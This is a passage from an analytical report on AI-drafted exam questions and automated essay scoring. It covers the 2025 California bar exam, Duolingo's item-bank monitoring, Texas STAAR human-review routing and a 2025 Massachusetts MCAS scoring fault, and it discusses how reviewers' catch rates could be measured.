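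### AI-assisted questions in front of test takers

*Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development* (Ouazzani, 2026) found that AI-assisted questions were systematically easier than traditional ones in a field test for Part One of the Certified Internal Auditor exam, which candidates take around the world. They were easier both by the proportion of correct answers and by a statistical model that estimates difficulty and discrimination together, even after allowing for differences between regions. The two kinds of question were about equally good at separating strong candidates from weak ones, but fewer of the AI-assisted questions' distractors (wrong answer options) were chosen by enough candidates to be effective.

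The dissertation's public abstract doesn't give the size of the difference in difficulty or describe how experts reviewed the questions, and the university won't release the full text until May 2028. Readers therefore can't yet tell whether the difference was large enough to matter or whether a stricter review would have removed it.

Weak distractors would explain at least some of it. Suppose 60% of candidates know the answer to a four-option question and the rest guess among the options that look plausible. If all three distractors are plausible, 70% will answer correctly (0.60 + 0.40 × 1/4). If only one is plausible, 80% will (0.60 + 0.40 × 1/2). A reviewer who checks that each distractor is wrong could approve both versions, because implausible distractors are still wrong.

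Easy questions aren't always bad, and an exam for new professionals needs some. But a programme might wrongly assume that AI-assisted questions are as hard as the ones they replace. A field test prevents this mistake as long as someone uses the results when assembling the exam.

A pilot by the American Institutes for Research had both reviewers and test data for the same AI-written items, but it didn't test questions that had passed review. The pilot, described in *Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance* by Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell, used ChatGPT-4 to write 135 statements for the kind of personality questionnaires that employers give to job candidates, with 45 statements each for learning agility, proactivity and self-regulation. People rate how well each statement describes them, so there is no answer key to check.

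Four researchers reviewed the AI's statements. They judged that about 20% had nothing to do with the intended trait and that many were nearly identical. When the model had to write a negative statement, it just added the word "not". The published counts suggest that the pilot still included all 135 AI statements, alongside 126 by human writers. After 686 people responded to a mix of both, statistical analysis flagged a much larger proportion of the AI's statements than of the human-written ones for differences between demographic groups.

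This comparison put the AI at a disadvantage because Belwalkar and colleagues chose published human statements already known to be valid and reliable, while the AI's were new drafts. The finding that people with and without English as a first language responded differently to the AI's statements is weakly supported, because about 93% of the participants had English as their first language and only around 46 didn't.

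The final questionnaires, which kept 31 of the AI's statements and 34 of the human ones, were about equally reliable. The AI versions scored 0.83, 0.87 and 0.92 for the three traits, and the human versions scored 0.88, 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Keeping less than a quarter of the AI's drafts was apparently enough to produce a consistent questionnaire, though consistency doesn't show that it measures the right trait.

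The team could have learned more by comparing the reviewers' verdicts with the statistics for each statement. If the statements that reviewers called irrelevant also failed to fit with the others in the data, that would be good evidence that the reviewers judged well. Neither the main report nor its companion, *Using Generative AI for Item Development* (Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow), makes this comparison. The companion does report that even careful prompting produced statements that were redundant or flagged by the statistics, although the team told ChatGPT about the intended test takers and good item-writing practice and went through two rounds of prompts. Newer models may well follow such instructions better.

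### Why agreement and approval aren't enough

In *STAIR-AIG*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that takes reviewers through a structured assessment of AI-generated questions and saves their feedback to improve later prompts. To try it out, they had one human expert and four OpenAI models review questions on critical thinking. The models rated the questions consistently but leniently. The expert was stricter and more variable, and objected to some questions because they tested the wrong thing or were culturally insensitive.

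The trial had only one human reviewer, so it can't show whether experts using the tool agree with each other. The models' consistency isn't very reassuring either, since four models from one company may miss the same faults. The expert was probably right about at least some of the extra objections, but the study didn't start with questions whose faults were known, so it can't show whether the stricter reviews were more accurate.

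Acceptance rates have the same weakness. In a case study of its own software, Surpass reports on Inteleos, which certifies ultrasound specialists and other medical professionals. In 2025, Inteleos's expert panels accepted 575 of 966 questions written with Surpass's AI assistant (59.5%) and 2,355 of 4,558 written without it (51.7%). Surpass concludes that AI assistance improved quality, but the higher acceptance rate, like Surpass's count of edits, could also reflect less critical reviewing. Inteleos hasn't yet evaluated how the questions perform with candidates. It says experts lost some of the time they had saved because the AI gave inaccurate references and they had to look for other sources.

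A high revision rate is just as ambiguous. The experts who changed 75% of the questions on the social work test may have been catching real faults, or they may have made some of the changes out of personal preference.

### The February 2025 California bar exam

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, gave a new version of its bar exam to about 4,200 people in February 2025. Half of the score came from 200 multiple-choice questions. The State Bar wanted to let candidates take the exam remotely, mainly to save money, but its usual supplier, the National Conference of Bar Examiners, doesn't allow its questions in remote exams.

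According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the State Bar hired the test-preparation company Kaplan only six months before the exam to write new questions, a process on which the National Conference may spend up to three years. Some questions also came from the State Bar's own exam for first-year law students. In October 2024, staff realised that these sources didn't cover several legal topics, and they asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's statistical consultant, to supply the missing questions. ACS had already drafted 14 questions for a trial exam in November, and 11 of those did well enough in the trial to appear on the February exam.

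The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* explains how ACS produced the questions. ACS wrote prompts for each topic, ran them through ChatGPT, and edited the resulting questions into a standard structure. It didn't check them for legal accuracy or bias, or consider whether they suited new lawyers.

Panels drawn from 17 people, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, reviewed every question without knowing who or what had written it. A single legal expert then edited questions in all seven subjects, whereas the National Conference uses two experts for each subject, or 14 in all. The State Bar's expert didn't see 23 of the questions at this stage, because staff thought there was no time and wanted to keep the questions exactly as they were in the November trial.

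The State Bar told the court that at least one expert had reviewed every question before the exam, which is true only if one counts a final reading that an expert began 12 days beforehand. He found 60 questions that needed minor corrections and another six that might be legally inaccurate. By then the State Bar had printed the exam and uploaded it to the testing platform, and it didn't change any of the 66 questions.

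After the exam, ACS analysed the answers to decide which questions should count. The results for the three sources were very different:

| | AI-drafted (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Flagged for statistical problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Expert doubted legal accuracy | 0 | 4 | 2 |
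| Removed from scoring | 6 | 17 | 6 |
| Counted towards scores | 23 | 100 | 48 |

On one of the AI's criminal law questions, 34% of candidates chose the answer marked correct and 50% chose another. The question had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger candidates were less likely than weaker ones to choose the marked answer. A wrong key or a second defensible answer could easily produce this pattern.

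The difference in flagged questions is unlikely to be due to chance. It also appears within a single subject, criminal law and procedure, where ACS flagged 8 of the 14 AI-drafted questions but only 1 of the other 15. Staff used the AI to fill gaps, so its topics may have been harder to write about. But 11 of its 29 questions had already done well in a trial, while most of the other questions had not been through one.

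The State Bar's comparison of the sources made the AI's questions look better than they were because it left out questions with negative discrimination values. Among scored questions, the State Bar reported an average discrimination of 0.18 for the AI's, 0.21 for Kaplan's and 0.19 for those from the first-year exam. Adding back every removed question, using the values in the petition, lowers the averages to about 0.13 for the AI's and 0.18 for each of the other two sources. The AI's scored questions were also slightly easier, with 70% of candidates answering correctly on average, compared with 66% and 63%.

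### What the reviewers in California missed

None of the six questions that the expert thought might be legally inaccurate was among the 17 with negative discrimination. With numbers this small, that is roughly what one would expect if the two kinds of problem were unrelated. The statistics gave no reason to doubt three of the six. On one, 90% of candidates chose the answer marked as correct, and stronger candidates were more likely to choose it. The other two had been among the best-performing questions in the November trial. The expert also did not doubt the legal accuracy of any of the six AI-drafted questions that were later removed because of their statistics.

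The California State Auditor also checked what the reviewers had thought of the 29 removed questions. The panels had found issues with 17 (59%). In his first review, the expert had approved every one he saw, after making changes, but in his final reading he had found problems with 13 (45%). The auditor concluded that the review should have identified nearly all the questions with issues.

That judgment is harsher than the figures justify, because the State Bar removed some questions for reasons other than faults. It had planned to leave 25 questions unscored, and it removed some to balance the subjects. One of these, a contracts question, was answered correctly by 66% of candidates and had a discrimination of 0.23, above the exam's average. Another question may have failed because of a technical fault, since only a few candidates could answer it at all. However, 19 questions with statistical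 problems still counted toward scores.

The auditor also doesn't report how often the panels objected to questions that turned out fine. If the panels had found issues with 59% of all 200 questions, their verdicts would not have helped identify the bad ones.

We can work out the missing figure for the expert's final reading. He wanted changes to 66 questions, and 13 of those were later removed, so he must have wanted changes to 53 of the 171 that counted, or 31%. Four questions were removed only because of his legal doubts, so they don't independently confirm that he was right. Of the other 25 removed questions, he had wanted changes to 9, or 36%. His comments therefore did little to predict which questions would be removed. Most of his comments were about wording and grammar, though, and he wasn't trying to predict the statistics.

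### The AI questions and the exam's other failures

This exam is best known for problems that the AI questions didn't cause. The testing platform froze and crashed, proctors gave wrong information, and candidates struggled to copy and paste text. These failures led the State Bar to adjust the scoring, which raised the pass rate from about 36% to about 65%. The failures may also have made the statistics less precise for every question, but that wouldn't explain why the AI questions did so much worse than the others.

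The questions also had typos. The State Bar's executive director acknowledged that it hadn't copy-edited the questions and that she learned about some typos from Reddit, according to Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025). But the auditor says the admissions office checked grammar and style, so either the check was superficial or the two accounts conflict.

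Much of the anger about the AI questions concerned secrecy. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reported that staff hadn't told the State Bar's executive director or its governing board about them, and that the justices of the state Supreme Court didn't know either. Newsday quoted a critic who found it "just unbelievable" that non-lawyers had drafted questions with AI. The court accepted the scoring on 2 May 2025, but it said it "remains concerned over the process used to draft those questions" and ordered the State Bar to go back to the National Conference's questions for July, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025).

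The auditor criticised the rushed review, the lack of trials and the role of ACS, which had drafted questions, run the panels that reviewed them and then analysed how the questions performed. The auditor didn't consider the use of AI a mistake in itself. The State Bar plans to recruit three experts for each subject, and its board must now approve any use of AI to draft questions. The State Bar of California (2026) accepted all the auditor's recommendations but disputes some of the findings.

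### How to measure what reviewers catch

A study can show how many faults reviewers catch only if someone plants the faults or confirms them later. It then needs two figures:

catch rate = faulty questions flagged / all faulty questions

false-alarm rate = sound questions flagged / all sound questions

Two reviewers can have the same acceptance rate but differ in how well they detect faulty questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions are faulty and each reviewer accepts 80 and rejects 20. The first rejects 16 faulty questions and 4 sound ones, so the catch rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The second rejects 4 faulty questions and 16 sound ones, so both rates are 20%, which is what we would expect from rejecting 20 questions at random.

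Engelhard and colleagues used the right kind of design, but they reported overall accuracy instead of these two rates, and their study predates today's language models. No published study appears to have repeated it with AI-drafted questions. Duolingo may already have suitable data, because it mixes items with known verdicts into its reviewers' ordinary work.

A good study could start with questions that performed well in a field test and that a separate panel confirmed were sound. Researchers would make a copy of each question with a single fault, such as marking a wrong answer as correct, making a distractor defensible, citing an outdated rule or requiring knowledge the test isn't meant to measure. For each question, reviewers would see either the sound or the faulty version, chosen at random and mixed in with ordinary AI drafts. Researchers would tell some reviewers that a person wrote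 the questions and others that AI did, to see whether the label affects how carefully they read.

The share of faulty questions should be realistic. In real work, reviewers may read dozens of good questions in a row, but if every second question in a study is faulty, they will soon start looking for faults. If each reviewer read 100 questions and 10 were faulty, 25 reviewers would provide 250 judgments of faulty questions, enough to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% under the AI label would take about 29 reviewers in each group. In practice, both numbers of reviewers should be somewhat higher, because some faults are harder to spot than others and some reviewers are more careful.

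Planted faults may be easier to find than those a model produces itself. To study the model's own faults, a programme could have two panels review the same AI drafts separately, then have other experts confirm each fault found. Suppose that panel A finds 40 real faults, panel B finds 30, and 24 of these faults are found by both. Panel A has caught 24 of B's 30, or 80%, which suggests that there are about 40 / 0.80 = 50 faults in total. Together the panels have found 46, so about four remain. The true number is higher if both panels tend to miss the same faults, which is quite likely when their members have similar training.

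Neither method would work for faults that show up only in test takers' answers, because nobody can reliably make a question harder for one group by rewording it. Researchers would have to use old questions that thousands of people had already answered. They could pair each question that was harder for one group with a similar one that wasn't, and ask reviewers which was which. Guessing would be right half the time, so a fairness panel that scored close to 50% would have little ability to predict this kind of bias, even if it was good at removing stereotypes.

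## Does checking finished questions come too late?

AI can now produce far more questions than reviewers have time to read. *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE* (Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino, 2026) describes an earlier project in which four psychologists read thousands of generated questionnaire items and kept fewer than 100. To save experts this work, developers let software make the first selection. Whoever wrote the instructions and set up the screening may therefore have made the most important choices before an expert sees a question.

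### What screening software throws away

Reviewers can still catch a faulty question that the software fails to screen out, but they never see a sound question that it discards. Losing sound questions hardly matters if new ones are easy to produce, unless the discarded ones have something in common.

In Maeda and Lu's study of state test items, the screening model tended to give harder items a higher probability of rejection. This was partly justified, because the testing programme had rejected some items for being too hard. But in the auditors' exam, AI-assisted questions were already too easy compared with traditional ones, and a screen like this could remove the hard ones that an exam needs. Someone reading the remaining questions one at a time probably wouldn't notice that the hard ones were missing. At its strict setting, Maeda and Lu's model also discarded 69% of the acceptable English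 items.

Most studies of screening look only at the items that pass. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a panel of AI models rejects about 36% of generated practice exercises. Eight experienced teachers rated 446 of the exercises that passed and judged 86.5% good and 2.2% factually wrong. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show how many good exercises the panel rejected.

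### How software compares meanings

Some screening software relies on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "I enjoy social events with lots of people" and "I thrive in ..." share almost no words, but their embeddings should be similar.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

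similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, near the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, which means no similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and different models produce different embeddings for the same sentence.

### Five embedding models and 32,000 statements

Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, tested how much the choice of embedding model affects what experts would see. The study used personality questionnaire statements covering the Big Five traits, such as conscientiousness. Each trait had four attributes, such as "organised" and "prudent".

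Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 3 27B, wrote the statements. Half the time they received only the names of the traits and attributes. Otherwise they received definitions and typical behaviours, and software rejected any statement that used the names. Each of the 400 runs produced 80 statements about one trait, for a total of 32,000.

Brooks then put the statements through the same steps with each of five embedding models:

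1. The embedding model turned each statement into a list of between 768 and 4,096 numbers.
2. Software removed statements that nearly repeated others.
3. It linked similar statements into a network and looked for clusters. It repeated this on 100 varied versions of the data and dropped any statement that stayed in its cluster less than 75% of the time. Brooks used two methods of building the network, TMFG and graphical lasso, and these are the two screening methods that the study compares.
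4. It ranked the surviving statements by how much closer each was to the description of its intended attribute than to that of the nearest rival.
5. It chose two main statements and two reserves for each of the 20 attributes, which gave a draft questionnaire, or *form*, of 40 main statements for experts to review.

Brooks tested 20 combinations of language model, instructions and embedding model. One couldn't be fully evaluated because a step of the analysis failed. In the other 19, every form was complete, with the right number of statements for every attribute. But when Brooks changed only the embedding model, the two resulting forms shared a median of just 6 of their 40 main statements.

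Brooks also compared a rule that accepted a statement if either screening method kept it with one that required both. The stricter rule removed 35% of the eligible statements, but the resulting forms still shared a median of 29 out of 40 statements. This doesn't prove that the embedding model matters more than the rule, because changing the model affected both the screening and the ranking.

The embedding models ranked the similarity of statements in broadly the same way. The correlation between two models' rankings of all the pairs in a run averaged 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the models. But only four of about 400 statements were selected for each attribute, so a small change in ranking could replace most of the four. On average, two models' top fours had only one statement in common.

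The five embedding models could also differ on what a statement measured. One statement about acknowledging someone else's superior skill was meant to show humility. Three models placed it closest to "humble", and the other two placed it closest to "compassionate".

Screening sometimes removed every statement for an attribute. With TMFG and the embedding model BGE-M3, this happened to 119 of 1,596 groups of 20 statements, compared with 27 of 1,600 with the largest Qwen embedding model. The final forms were still complete because each drew on 20 runs per trait, but a developer who generated only one run might have no statements left to review for that attribute.

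### How worrying the result is

An overlap of 6 out of 40 is low, but much higher than chance. Two forms filled at random from 400 different statements per attribute would usually have no main statements in common. And if dozens of statements about being organised are equally good, it doesn't matter which two the experts see.

Brooks can't tell whether the forms were equally good, because the study was a simulation in which no experts judged them and nobody answered the questionnaires. Software that screens mathematics questions can also try to solve them, which might make its choices more stable than they were in this study. The result shows that a complete, balanced form isn't evidence of neutral selection, but it doesn't show that the selection did any harm.

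There is some evidence that questionnaires made this way can work. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues, who developed the screening procedure that Brooks adapted, gave each of five AI-written questionnaires to about 1,000 Americans. In three, people's answers grouped the statements exactly by the five intended traits, and in the other two, only one or two statements were out of place. But they didn't test an unscreened questionnaire, so it is unclear how much the screening helped.

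Brooks recommends giving reviewers more of the history, including statements that narrowly missed selection and those for which the methods gave different results. Experts could then question the software's choices, but they would have more to read.

### Moving experts from the questions to the instructions

Another response is to use experts' time before the software produces anything. If a model keeps making the same mistake, fixing the instructions once should be quicker than fixing every question, as the Swiss instructor found with the Airbnb data.

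Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this on a related task in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*. A *Q-matrix* is a table that shows which skills or misconceptions each question involves. The question "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" would have a 1 in the column for the mistake behind the distractor 2/5. Filling in the table takes experts a long time, and they often disagree.

The researchers used a 26-question test about heat and temperature. Its developers had already linked the questions to common misconceptions, such as the belief that metals are naturally colder than other materials. Several language models then made their own tables of these links, following increasingly detailed instructions. In the first main version of the instructions, the researchers listed the known misconceptions and asked the models to rate their confidence in each link. In the second, they added rules,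 such as checking that the misconception could plausibly lead to a wrong answer.

For the third version, five physics education researchers with doctorates each analysed the same five questions, which had 25 answer options in total, and explained their reasoning. They discussed their answers and turned them into worked examples for the model.

To compare the tables, the team used each one in a program that predicted which questions about 614 students would get right. These are the results for GPT-5's most confident links:

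| Source of the table | AUC (higher is better) | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The test's developers | 0.717 | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 with a list of misconceptions | 0.715 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5 with rules added | 0.727 | 0.398 |
| GPT-5 with experts' examples added | 0.780 | 0.386 |

The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of being right to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. The prediction error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

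The experts' examples clearly improved GPT-5's AUC. The evidence from prediction error is weaker, because most of the improvement in that measure came from the rules. With the examples, the error fell slightly for three of the six models and rose very slightly for the other three. GPT-5's result was also the best of dozens of combinations, so some of its lead may be luck. Zhang and colleagues caution that a table can predict answers better without describing students' thinking correctly.

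The study doesn't report how many hours the experts spent. Five people each analysing five questions makes 25 analyses, while one expert could have covered the whole test with 26 analyses. The method would therefore have saved little or no work here, but it could save a lot on a bank of 1,000 questions if the same examples worked for all of them.

This study also doesn't show that better instructions lead to better questions, because the models only classified existing ones. *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics* (Russell-Lasalandra and Golino, 2026) provides more direct evidence from simulations of questionnaire writing. The best approach was adaptive prompting, which shows the model what it has already written and tells it not to repeat itself. The benefit was greater with more capable models.

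Good instructions don't make the final check unnecessary, though. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions for Vietnam's grade 12 mathematics curriculum, using as a guide 4,555 exam questions that teachers had labelled by format and difficulty. The system checked and repaired its own drafts, and it approved a draft for 47 of 50 requests. But when experts judged the drafts without knowing which model had written them, they considered at most 56.8% ready for teachers to use. The remaining problems included formatting errors, invalid statements and missing steps in solutions.

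Instructions also carry the same risk as templates, since one expert's mistake could end up in thousands of questions.

### Watching questions after release

Duolingo has two human reviews before questions are released on the Duolingo English Test, and a system called AQuAP helps staff monitor the questions afterwards. Many of AQuAP's measures show whether the company has enough questions and uses them evenly. A large, evenly used pool makes memorising questions less useful.

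The main measure is *effective bank size*, the number of tests the company could assemble before repeating a question:

effective bank size = questions of one type in the bank / questions of that type in each test

A bank of 800 questions with 20 in each test has an effective size of 40. Von Davier and colleagues recommend at least 20 for high-stakes tests. But this figure assumes that the software uses every question equally often, so they multiply it by a measure of how evenly it does so:

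evenness = exp(H) / n, with H = −(sum of p × ln p)

Here n is the number of questions and p is each question's share of all uses. If the software used only 200 of the 800 questions, each equally often, exp(H) would be 200 and evenness would be 0.25. The adjusted bank size would be 10, well below the recommended minimum.

*Exposure* is the share of tests in which a question appears. A common ceiling for high-stakes tests is about 20%. The system's designers also want to track exposure among people of similar ability, because an adaptive test might show a question to most strong candidates but to few others. They count rarely used questions too, since these may not suit the people taking the test.

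Different signals call for different human decisions. If the effective bank size falls, staff can order more questions of that type. If a question is rarely used, experts can put it into wider use, review it or retire it. They can also get a separate alert when response times change, which may mean a question has leaked. If reviewers have to edit many new drafts, the instructions for generating them may need work. Experts look at the measures together, and the paper doesn't set a fixed trigger for most of these decisions.

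The dashboard doesn't yet include the adjusted bank size, exposure by ability or checks on how well questions and distractors work. Duolingo currently analyses these separately and plans to add them. Exposure figures wouldn't reveal a wrong answer key. The paper also has no figures on how many faulty questions monitoring has found or how many hours it takes.

### Who pays for control after release

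Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026) explain in *S2A3* how Duolingo's software handles the vocabulary questions that the company adds to the live test without pretesting. The software keeps a range of plausible values for each question's difficulty and discrimination. Before choosing a question, it draws a value at random from each range and favours the questions that would be most informative if those values were right. Questions with uncertain values therefore sometimes get used, and each answer narrows the range. The software gradually uses questions with poor discrimination less, "without manual curation".

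In 100,000 simulated tests, estimated abilities correlated with true abilities at 0.83 to 0.90, and letting the software explore uncertain questions made almost no difference to accuracy. Adjusted for uneven use, the bank's size was about 300 questions out of a possible 595. But the simulated questions followed the company's statistical model, so the results give little idea of how quickly the software would stop using a question with a wrong answer key.

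This approach takes little expert time, but it means scoring some test takers on faulty questions. Suppose 1% of 10,000 new questions have a wrong key and it takes 300 answers to expose each one. The test would then score 30,000 answers against a wrong key, although each would count for less than usual. The method also needs many test takers, so a licensing exam with 200 candidates a year couldn't rely on it. If a bad question just gradually drops out of the test, nobody may find out what was wrong with it, and the same instructions could produce more like it.

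### Comparing the options per expert hour

No published study appears to have compared these uses of experts' time. An obvious measure would be the number of faults that experts catch per hour, but it would be unfair to anyone who prevents faults. Suppose, as in the earlier gatekeeper example, that 20% of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faults without rejecting any sound drafts. Suppose also that each review takes 15 minutes and that 20 hours of work on the instructions would halve the share of faulty drafts:

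| | 400 hours of review | 20 hours on instructions, 380 of review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 1,600 | 1,520 |
| Faulty drafts among them | 320 | 152 |
| Faults caught | 256 | 122 |
| Faulty questions accepted | 64 | 30 |
| Sound questions accepted | 1,280 | 1,368 |

Better instructions produce more sound questions and fewer faulty ones, but the experts catch less than half as many faults. The comparison should therefore measure the faults that remain and the sound questions produced for the same number of hours. With these assumptions, working on the instructions increases the number of sound questions only if the project takes more than 180 hours. In a smaller project, experts would produce more sound questions by spending that time on review, though a larger share of the accepted questions would be faulty.

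A fair trial would give several teams the same language model, test plan and number of expert hours. Some teams would spend all their time reviewing finished questions, some would first improve the instructions, and some would save part of their time to investigate problems found in a field test. A separate panel would then look for faults in the accepted questions without knowing which team had produced them. The researchers would also count how many answers each faulty question affected before it was removed.

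The panel would need to check about 780 questions from each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the table, which is between 4.8% and 2.2% of accepted questions being faulty. At 15 minutes each, that is almost 200 hours per approach. The panel should also read a random sample of the drafts that the software discarded. If 30% of 200 discarded drafts were sound, the true share among all discarded drafts would probably be between 24% and 36%. The panel could also see whether the sound drafts were mostly hard questions or questions on particular topics.

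## Which answers should people score?

Expert time is as scarce in scoring as in question writing. A state that can have people read only a quarter of its answers has to choose which quarter, and each way of choosing finds some kinds of mistake and misses others.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives detailed figures on how the state chooses which answers people score. It covers the English-language reading and writing tests for grades 3 to 8 and two high school courses. Each test asked for two short answers and an essay, and students wrote 9,690,388 answers in all.

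### How Texas chose in spring 2024

The scoring software sorted the answers in four steps:

1. It gave an automatic zero to answers that met certain simple conditions. These included blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays with 80% of their text copied from the reading passage or the question. No person scored these answers.
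2. It sent about 10% of the other answers to people at random.
3. It sent answers with unusual features to expert scorers. Some contained many words that weren't in the engine's training data. Others were very short essays with more than the lowest score, or essays whose two engine scores were more than one point apart.
4. It sent people the answers on which the engine's confidence was in the lowest tenth.

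The human scorers didn't see the engine's score, and their score became the score of record. Two people read each of these essays. Most short answers had one reader, and about a quarter had two.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random check | 634,980 | 291,526 | 926,506 (9.6%) |
| Unusual features | 103,508 | 118,963 | 222,471 (2.3%) |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 | 531,613 | 1,588,547 (16.4%) |
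| **Total** | **1,795,422** | **942,102** | **2,737,524 (28.2%)** |

More than a tenth of the answers went to human scorers for low confidence because Cambium, the scoring contractor, trained the engine twice. Cambium first trained it on answers from earlier field tests, so that it was ready when testing began. A few days after testing ended, Cambium retrained the engine on some of that spring's randomly chosen answers and rescored everything. In each round, people scored the tenth of answers for which the engine's confidence was lowest, and the two groups only partly overlapped.

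The agency's introduction says that the engine alone scored 72.2% of answers. But people scored 28.2%, so the correct figure is 71.8%, which appears on a later page. The 72.2% is right for short answers, so someone may have used the wrong total.

### How the engine's confidence is worked out

The confidence figure comes from a separate statistical model that predicts whether the engine's score will match a person's. To train it, Cambium uses answers that people have scored and that it kept out of the engine's own training. Each answer counts as 1 if the engine matched the final human score and 0 if it didn't. A method called probit regression then finds the patterns in the engine's output that best predict a match:

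probability of a match = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x values describe the engine's output for one answer, and the b values are weights learned from the training answers. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

An engine might calculate a 48% chance that a short answer deserves 1 point and a 47% chance that it deserves 2. It would award 1 point, but with low confidence, because scores chosen by such a small margin often differ from a person's. If the chances were 96% and 3%, confidence would be much higher. For essays, Cambium calculates confidence separately for ideas and for conventions, puts the two figures on the same scale and adds them.

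Cambium had limited data for some of the training. For the English II essay, it had only 2,515 scored essays for the second round of training, and it set aside 376 of them to train the confidence model and test the engine. Two people had agreed on the scores for most of the answers it received for retraining, so the confidence model had few examples of answers on which human scorers disagree.

Using the lowest tenth for every question also has a drawback, because some questions are much easier to score than others. On an English I question that asked students to rewrite sentences, the engine and a person agreed on 98.2% of randomly chosen answers. On a grade 4 reading question, they agreed on only 72.4%. Yet Texas sent people 75,321 low-confidence answers to the English I question and only 63,919 to the grade 4 question. The same number of readers would probably have found more disagreements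 if Texas had set one minimum probability of agreement for all questions.

### Answers that are hard for people too

The results for short answers show that the confidence model worked, but also that people struggled with the answers it picked out:

| Short answers | Exact agreement, two people | Exact agreement, engine and person | Kappa, two people | Kappa, engine and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
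| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On randomly chosen answers, the engine matched a person's score slightly more often than a second person did. On answers the engine scored with low confidence, it did clearly worse than a second person. Out of 1,000 such answers, a person would disagree with the engine on 275 and with another person on 211. One person's score is therefore probably better than the engine's on these answers, but it may still be wrong.

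A second human reading of some of these answers would be more useful than a first reading of an easier one. On the English I rewriting question, the engine's score matched a person's on 95.1% of even the low-confidence answers, while two people's scores matched on 94.6%. Having people score those 75,321 answers gained very little, and Texas could have used the time for second readings of answers to harder questions.

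As a rough estimate from the averages, low-confidence routing found roughly 40% of the disagreements on short answers, twice as many as a random selection of the same size would have found. About 19% of the short answers remaining after the random draw went to people because of low confidence. The engine disagreed with a person on 27.5% of these, or about 5 in every 100 short answers, and the overall disagreement rate was about 13 in every 100. The routing still left something like 400,000 short answers with an engine score that a person might not have given. Many of these aren't mistakes, because another person might have agreed with the engine.

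### Zeros that nobody checks

About 2% of short answers and 10% of essays got an automatic zero. In grade 3, nearly 16% of essays did, usually because they were too short or mostly copied. The rules for automatic zeros are probably right nearly all the time, since an eight-word essay can hardly develop an idea. But a pupil who copied most of an essay might have made a good point in the rest.

The random check appears to leave out answers that get an automatic zero. It covered 8.5% of all grade 3 essays, which is about 10% of those without an automatic zero, and the other grades fit the same pattern. Roughly 440,000 answers therefore got a zero that no person would see unless someone asked for a rescore. Checking a sample of them would take little work. If people read 3,000 of these answers, chosen at random, and found no mistakes, the error rate would very likely be below 0.1%.

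In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, Menchaca (2026) recalls that critics had already objected to a spike in zeros on writing questions in the first round of tests scored by computer. State officials pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the exam. The spring 2024 figures give the officials some support, because in the random sample the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did on each of the eight essays, although that comparison leaves out the automatic zeros.

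### The Massachusetts failure of 2025

*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department, describes simpler rules for the state's MCAS tests. In grades 3 to 8, an engine scores every essay and people also score 10% of them. In grade 10, the engine and a person both score every essay. Only people score the other written answers.

In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the pupils' essays and told the principal and district leaders. Boston.com reported the case in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Assistant superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge said two essays seemed to be off by one and two points. A third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. Lowell could report the problem in time because the state was still letting districts question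 their preliminary results. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and arranged for the affected essays to be rescored.

The state blamed a temporary technical fault and said it had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. It also said the fault had affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures are inconsistent, since 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

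Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people check 10% of the answers might not be enough for such important scores. A larger sample would find more wrong scores, but how people analyse the sample may matter more than its size.

### How a rare fault disappears in an average

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that people had given a second score to a random 10% of all 750,000 essays. The sample would contain 75,000 essays, about 140 of them with a wrong score. Even if the engine would otherwise have matched a person on all 140, the agreement rate would fall by only

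140 / 75,000 = 0.0019, or about 0.2 percentage points

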